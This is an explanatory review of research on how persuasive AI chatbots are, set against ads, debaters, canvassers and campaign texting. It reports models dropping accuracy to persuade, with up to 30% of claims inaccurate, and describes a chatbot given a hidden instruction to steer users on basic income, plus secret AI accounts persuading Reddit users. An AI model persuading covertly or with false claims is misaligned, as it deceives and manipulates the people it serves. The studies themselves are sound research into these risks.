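When people hold a text conversation with a language model that argues for a policy, their agreement with the policy typically rises by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Presidential campaign advertisements moved ratings of their targets by only about 1 point, even when researchers paid people to watch them. Part of the gap is due to opinions on policies being easier to move than opinions of presidential candidates. But models have also been more persuasive than advertisements on the same policy, and in text conversations they have been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. All of these results come from survey experiments, so they measure the effect on people who read or watch the whole message.

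### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It paired 76,977 UK adults with 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Across all the conditions tested, the conversations raised ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

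Much of this effect didn't require a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for those who talked to it. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. The smaller American experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The *Science* study was large enough to detect a difference of 3 points, so its result is probably the better guide.

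Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The training companies add afterwards to shape a model's behaviour seemed to matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Having them imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain, but a second method worked better. The researchers trained a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

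Such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, the study's headline figure, but the average gains were smaller. For models whose weights anyone can download, the second method added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3, or about 32%. For the leading companies' own models, it added 0.6 points to 9.8, or about 6%. It therefore mainly helped weaker models catch up. With this training, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as the older GPT-4o.

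The prompt, meaning the instructions given to the model, also mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (the approach behind the Miami study of prejudice) did worse than the simple instruction, although psychologists have recommended both. They may still work for human canvassers, since people may respond differently to a machine's empathy. Personalizing the argument added less than half a point.

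The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they were opposed at the start.

These gains came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' checkable claims accurate across the whole study. When the newer GPT-4o got the instruction to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where several of the researchers work, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones.

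### Candidates and ballot measures

On the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that tested chatbots during election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they assigned some 2,300 people to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations had three rounds of messages and lasted about six minutes. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

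The effects on voters' views of candidates were modest. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put them at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

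Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, compared with about 4.5 points for professional video advertisements on policy issues. Only about 500 people took part, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern resembles what Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigning, which influenced ballot measures much more easily than general elections. On these figures, a chatbot moves opinions two to four times as much as an advertisement in either kind of contest, though presidential races are still hard to influence.

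But before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, even though the candidates there had party labels too. One possible reason is that Americans had already heard more about Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had heard about their candidates. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which would be consistent with that explanation. The countries differ in many other ways, though, and the experiments weren't designed to explain the difference in results.

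### Are chatbots better than advertisements?

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models. In the first, they randomly assigned some people to watch a 30- to 60-second video, instead of talking to a chatbot, that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

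For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. That gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures are based on how many people ended up on the persuader's side, so they aren't directly comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

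The earlier study, which Chen and Kalla also worked on, used Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, and found it no more persuasive than campaign advertising. So models seem to have improved. However, people also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the video. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which must have taken several minutes. The video may well have been more effective per minute of attention.

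In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 followed at 15.6 and 14.7, and xAI's Grok 4 came last at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap heavily, but on the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, Claude also led Grok by 6 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mostly useful as evidence that models with similar general abilities can differ noticeably in how well they persuade.

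### Against champion debaters

A skilled person is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which either a human or an AI tried to persuade participants by text, without telling them which it was. The experiments included 6,923 people. The first three covered ten UK policies, and the researchers instructed the models to use facts and evidence.

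The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international contest, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and received about eight hours of paid research time. They earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI, and the four best won prizes of £250 to £1,000. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm earned £140 an hour.

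| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary workers, but the AI was more persuasive than they were on all ten policies. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the human groups. No individual human was clearly better than the AI, but each debater held only about 18 conversations, so an exceptional one would have been hard to identify.

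Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their conversations had worked, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

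The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage seems to have come from writing far more in each reply rather than from better phrasing, and people running a real campaign would have no reason to limit how much it writes.

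The setup probably held the humans back somewhat. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, though a campaign worker could. They also had to persuade strangers in writing, so the AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already trust, such as the family doctors who campaigned against Truman's health plan.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

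That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is better established. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment, and the experiment doesn't show whether the AI would still outperform the canvassers if more money were at stake.

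### Do more facts make a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades well because it can make so many checkable claims in a conversation. In the *Science* study, prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce larger effects, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant.

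Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down reduced their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points.

However, these results don't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The slower AI wrote shorter messages and made people wait, and either could have made it less persuasive. The correlation across prompts in the *Science* study was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the 95% interval was 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak.

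The results for the coached debaters also don't fit the theory well. Coaching raised their number of claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each claim may be more persuasive when a human makes it, or something else about the debaters' messages may compensate for having fewer claims.

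Extra claims probably also have diminishing returns. At 0.3 points each, going from the *Science* study's average of 5.6 claims to 37 would add more than 9 points, but the AI that faced the debaters did only about 4 points better than the *Science* average. This comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and models. Diminishing returns matter because newer models seem to make more claims without special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.9 times as many claims per message as in the *Science* study, using the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issues.

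The most direct challenge comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the same fact-heavy prompt and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive, although chatbots may be more likely to suggest one to people who already seem convinced. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was rather than counting claims, so their study isn't an exact test of the theory, but it does show that telling a model to use facts won't reliably make it more persuasive.

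Another approach is to forbid the model to use facts. When Lin and colleagues did this, the effect fell by more than half, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse in other ways. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, gives this objection some support. Its chatbots wrote an average of 829 words per conversation without facts, compared with 1,226 in the standard version, so removing facts also removed about a third of the text.

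Information seems likely to explain much of why opinions change, but the number of claims is probably only a rough measure of it. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

In the study of expert persuaders, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also bad at detecting false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. In the *Science* study, telling a model to use fabricated information produced slightly more false claims but no detectable gain in persuasion.

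The danger is that a persuader with a weak case can keep arguing after running out of true arguments. Tobacco companies did something similar, but health officials and journalists could answer them. In these experiments, nobody was there to correct the AI.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns often want people to act, and the arguments that change opinions may not be the ones that get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could open a separate page and sign with their name and email address, and they counted as having signed only if they completed every step.

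The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The second experiment used some different petitions and several prompts designed to get people to act, so the larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the models had improved.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second experiment, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced,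 which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

One likely reason for the difference is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. The 19.7 points therefore largely measure mobilization, and don't mean that the AI converted a fifth of the people it talked to. For some campaigns, mobilization is more useful than conversion. Whitaker and Baxter's club resolutions, for example, didn't depend on first changing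 average opinion.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and some participants may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The experiments can't show whether a chatbot could get people to do something more demanding, such as attend a meeting or change their vote.

### A willing listener and a full conversation

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part in paid research. In the study of expert persuaders, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation. The researchers screened out people who didn't engage properly, and the software made each side wait its turn. No opponent interrupted, and no rival chatbot argued the other case afterwards. These conditions set reach and attention close to 100% in the formula for a campaign's effect on the whole public, and they remove the opposition.

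Participants in the *Science* study seem not to have minded talking to the models. They could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already set aside time for a survey. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which Waldron calls "a high bar to clear".

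Whether a chatbot changes more minds than an advertisement depends partly on how many people each one reaches. Among likely Trump voters, the chatbot had four times the effect of a candidate's advertisement. At that ratio, the advertisement would still change more minds in total if fewer than one person completed the conversation for every four who watched the advertisement. The conversations with those voters took about six minutes, whereas an advertisement takes perhaps 30 seconds.

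## Will people give persuasive AI their attention?

Outside paid research, few people have so far given persuasive AI much attention. When American campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026, most of the voters seem to have ignored them. In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that argued with its users whenever their own questions gave it an opportunity moved their opinions about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. Campaigns struggled to get people's attention long before AI. This may be easier for chatbots than it was for leaflets, because many people already use chatbots for other reasons.

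### What the 1940s studies found

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May until the presidential election. They reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) that only about 8% switched from one party to the other. The people who followed the campaign most closely had usually made up their minds already, and they tended to see more of their own side's material than the other's. The voters who might still have changed their minds read and listened to the least campaign material.

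The survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley argued more generally in *Some Reasons Why Information Campaigns Fail* (1947) that sending out more information wasn't enough. Some people knew little about any public issue, and the people who were already interested learned the most. People also looked for information that suited their existing views. They could interpret the same facts differently, or learn them without changing their attitudes.

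For six months from September 1947, local groups in Cincinnati tried to teach the whole city about the United Nations. They handed out nearly 60,000 pieces of literature and sent speakers to some 2,800 clubs, and radio stations ran up to 150 short announcements a week. Shirley Star and Helen MacGill Hughes (1950) compared surveys from before and after the campaign and found that the share of people who did not know the UN's main purpose had gone from 30% to 28%. In both surveys, about a third understood how the veto worked. One woman had heard the campaign's slogan over and over but never found out what it meant.

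The campaign mostly reached people who were already interested in the UN. There was no comparison city, so outside events could have hidden some of the campaign's effect. For instance, relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, which might have lowered people's hopes for the UN. But it's hard to see how that would have stopped them from learning what the UN was for.

People don't ignore everything. The news that smoking might cause lung cancer reached nearly everyone, partly because it made the front pages and presumably also because it concerned people's own health. Few policy campaigns have either advantage.

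Laboratory experiments on persuasion found much larger effects than studies of real campaigns. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland attributed this partly to the fact that real audiences choose what to hear.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to study what happens when people use one for their own purposes. It had web search, voice and most of the other features of commercial products. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who enrolled were more politically engaged than the average voter.

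For four weeks the researchers paid participants to try the chatbot on tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
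- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or AI. They instructed the chatbot to wait for such an opening and add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was not to mention basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

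| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, but the 1-point change in support for monthly payments is not distinguishable from zero (the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7). On the five-point scale, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about as large an effect as one of the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues paid people to watch.

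### Why did covert persuasion do so little?

Many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

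But low exposure explains only part of the gap. People in the covert group were more likely, by 51 percentage points, to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the open conversation was still about five times as effective as the covert remarks on people who received them.

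Some of the remaining difference is probably due to length. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had also planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small. Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted, so the tenfold gap may exaggerate the difference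 in lasting persuasion.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that concealment wasn't the main obstacle. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The test was not preregistered, but its result fits the idea that a covert argument can work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject.

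More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion in the main experiment. Using conversations from before the experiment, the researchers predicted how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third then had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions moved no further than the bottom third's. This is a weak test. If every such conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The result shows that a few extra remarks don't have a large effect, but it doesn't show what effect fifty would have.

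The covert instruction also made people like the product less. Participants who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it than those who used the ordinary one, and less willing by the same amount to recommend it to a friend. They did not measurably reduce their use during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it. More forceful persuasion would probably put people off more. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages, a model trained to predict people's preferences rated them 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. A company that uses a popular chatbot to persuade people therefore risks losing some of the attention that makes the chatbot useful for persuasion.

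Velez and colleagues think parts of their study design made persuasion easier than usual. They picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to keep talking, and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and changed nothing else about it, whereas a company could train a model to persuade or give it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A company could also slant answers on many subjects instead of promoting one policy, although outside auditors would have more chances to notice.

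The choice of model could also matter. In a separate survey experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on basic income by 0.82 SD and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56 SD. DeepSeek was the default on the platform, and only 28% of participants switched to the mode that used Claude. But a more persuasive model would not have had more opportunities to persuade people unless they had talked to it about different things.

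### How often do people discuss politics with chatbots?

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when someone asks it about politics, but such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its Claude chatbot in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%.

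Results from the experimental platform were similar. Only 0.74% of its conversations concerned the midterms, even though 83% of the participants had voted in 2024. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. A campaign about almost any other issue would therefore have had fewer opportunities to raise its subject than the one about basic income.

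A small share of chatbot conversations can still involve many people. If Americans had, hypothetically, 100 million conversations with chatbots in a week, 0.51% would be 510,000 conversations about elections, and 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for voting advice. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and engaged people are hard to persuade. This seems less true of people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for, since they presumably haven't decided.

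### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000, as calculated from those two figures. The identified AI advertisements made up less than 3% of all political advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

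The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 AI advertisements by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 advertisements in May. Both the count and the spending are probably too low. The researchers find AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the advertisements they track, so they could easily miss one with unremarkable AI footage and no disclaimer.

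These advertisements had little in common with the conversations that researchers have tested, because a viewer could not raise an objection and get an answer. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack advertisements that used AI-generated pictures to show candidates in compromising situations that never happened. An invented scene might hold attention better or do more damage than ordinary footage, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to have the effect of a ten-minute argument.

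In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026) nevertheless uses the midterms as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. Republican groups were behind about 90% of the AI advertising, and Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, a late swing should have lifted Republicans above their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

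The election result is very weak evidence, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. From 28 September to 11 October, advertisers also spent more on ordinary advertising for Republican Senate candidates ($267 million) than for Democratic ones ($196 million), according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). By Tadepalli's reasoning, the Republicans' defeat would count just as much against television advertising in general.

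The polling argument is better, because polls give at least a rough idea of what to expect. But polls already include anyone who changed their mind before the interview, and at least 43% of the AI spending (80 ÷ 187) had gone to advertisements identified by early September. Pollsters can also misjudge who will turn out. If AI advertisements work about as well as others, their effect would be under a percentage point, too small to detect given a four-point polling error. The midterms make it unlikely that AI advertisements moved voters by five or ten points, but they can't show whether the effect was zero or half a point.

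### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns did try real conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

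Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In Wisconsin, two organizations used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state supreme court. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, responded.

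Marty Santalucia of Vector Political gives higher figures in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one for every hundred texts. That rate and the 5–10% could both be right if campaigns text the same people several times. But Santalucia sells the service, and the Wisconsin figure is closer to what a campaign needs to know, which is how many of the people it tried to reach answered.

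Suppose 15% of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin then had a long conversation that moved them by 21 points, as the open conversation about basic income did. The campaign would have gained about 315 supporters, or 0.03% of the people texted. The opening text may have mattered more. If reading it moved the 1.09 million people who didn't reply by a tenth of a point, the campaign would have gained another 1,090 supporters.

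These assumptions are generous in one respect, because people who answer a political text may already support the candidate or may want to argue. The campaign might also have a more modest aim than persuasion, such as finding out which issues worry voters or reminding supporters to vote, and 10,000 replies could be quite useful for either.

Most recipients never saw an argument, so weak arguments don't really explain the low reply rates. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how the company Convos hoped to improve on the usual campaign text, which is a block of information and a link. Its chatbot sends a short "starter text" and then answers questions. That may make a conversation more pleasant for people who want one, but the starter text still goes to strangers who didn't ask for it.

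### Could AI get better at holding attention?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Cost estimates support this. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Each conversation cost them about five cents. Even if only one conversation in ten changed a voter's mind, the computing would cost 50 cents per voter persuaded, and nearly all the remaining spending would go on finding people who will talk. Making conversations free would therefore hardly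 reduce the total. A more persuasive model would reduce it, because the campaign would need to reach fewer people for each voter it persuaded.

Tadepalli finds a similar problem in foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience. Many of the operators had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

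Linch (2026), a writer at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, takes a different view but largely agrees with Simon about current systems. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch accepts that models beat professionals in short text conversations, but puts their overall ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, because the models have had so little visible effect on the world.

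*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion to include building relationships, starting movements and changing what people pay attention to. On this definition, getting attention is one of the skills that a better system might learn. Linch compares persuasive AI to people such as Bill Clinton, who was very good at getting voters to listen as well as at arguing, rather than to a message that hypnotizes whoever reads it. Linch thinks AI could become substantially better at persuasion than such people.

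People may give persuasive AI their attention, but the evidence is indirect. Linch cites a case in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum and persuaded people at a rate that put the accounts around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Unlike participants in a survey experiment, the readers weren't paid, which makes the result more impressive in one way. However, people post on the forum, "Change My View", because they want to hear counterarguments. The result therefore shows that a model can persuade people who are looking for an argument, but not that it can make people want one. Linch has also become somewhat less confident that AI will exceed the best human persuaders before it can fully automate AI research.

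A more immediate reason to doubt Simon's conclusion is that people open chatbots themselves, often several times a day, whereas Lee's leaflets and the Wisconsin texts went to people who hadn't asked for them. Some people use companion chatbots for friendship or romance and talk to them for hours. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might give its opinions more weight than a participant in a four-week trial would. In the basic-income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform from the start and 0.021 SD among the rest, although a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

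Campaigns are already interested in what chatbots tell people who ask. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that found chatbots presented the Republican case on the economy more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggested that models are more likely to repeat a party's argument coherently if the party makes it consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. Campaigns that try to influence chatbots this way are doing something close to what Lee did when he sent leaflets to editors. They are trying to influence a source that people already consult, so they don't need to win people's attention themselves.

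The company that runs the chatbot has a more direct method, because it decides what users see when they open the product. Velez and colleagues used one news story and some suggested topics to nearly double the share of people their covert argument had reached in three weeks. A large company could test thousands of such suggestions and keep the ones people clicked on. It would then have to keep users on the policy for more than a sentence or two, and they could switch to another chatbot.

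## Do personalization and low cost overcome saturation and forgetting?

Personalization and low cost don't seem to have overcome saturation or forgetting so far. Telling a language model about the person it is talking to makes it only slightly more persuasive, and most of the effect of a conversation on policy opinions fades within months. AI has made conversations very cheap, but a campaign still has to pay to find people willing to have them. The main exception is a company whose chatbot people already use.

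### When more advertising stops paying

Commercial advertisers have the best data on saturation, because they can compare what they spend with what they sell. Their response curves, which plot sales against the amount of advertising, usually flatten. The first advertisements reach people who haven't heard of an offer, and later ones mostly reach people who have. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, a draft by Lewis and Rao (2013), writes the profit from advertising to one person as

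$$\text{profit} = m\,\beta(c) - c$$

where $c$ is the spending per person, $\beta(c)$ is the extra sales it produces and $m$ is the profit margin on those sales. A company should stop when another cent of advertising earns back only a cent. If it carries on, each further advertisement loses money, although the campaign as a whole can remain profitable for a while. A company that only checks whether its advertising pays overall can therefore overspend without noticing.

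Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated returns to TV advertising for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. They had no randomized experiment, so they used local differences in advertising that have little to do with local demand. These differences arise because stations sell much of their airtime in bulk and months ahead. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%, including later sales. For two-thirds of brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

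At a profit margin of 30%, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on an average week of advertising, given what it spent in other weeks. It lost 57 cents per dollar over its whole advertising schedule. Diminishing returns would produce this gap, since each week's advertisements come on top of others that people have already seen. However, the statistical model assumes some diminishing returns, so the gap isn't independent evidence of them. About a third of brands made money on their advertising overall.

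These were established brands that most shoppers already knew. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to new products. The difference between established and new products resembles the one between well-known presidential candidates and unfamiliar ballot measures.

### Why companies kept buying

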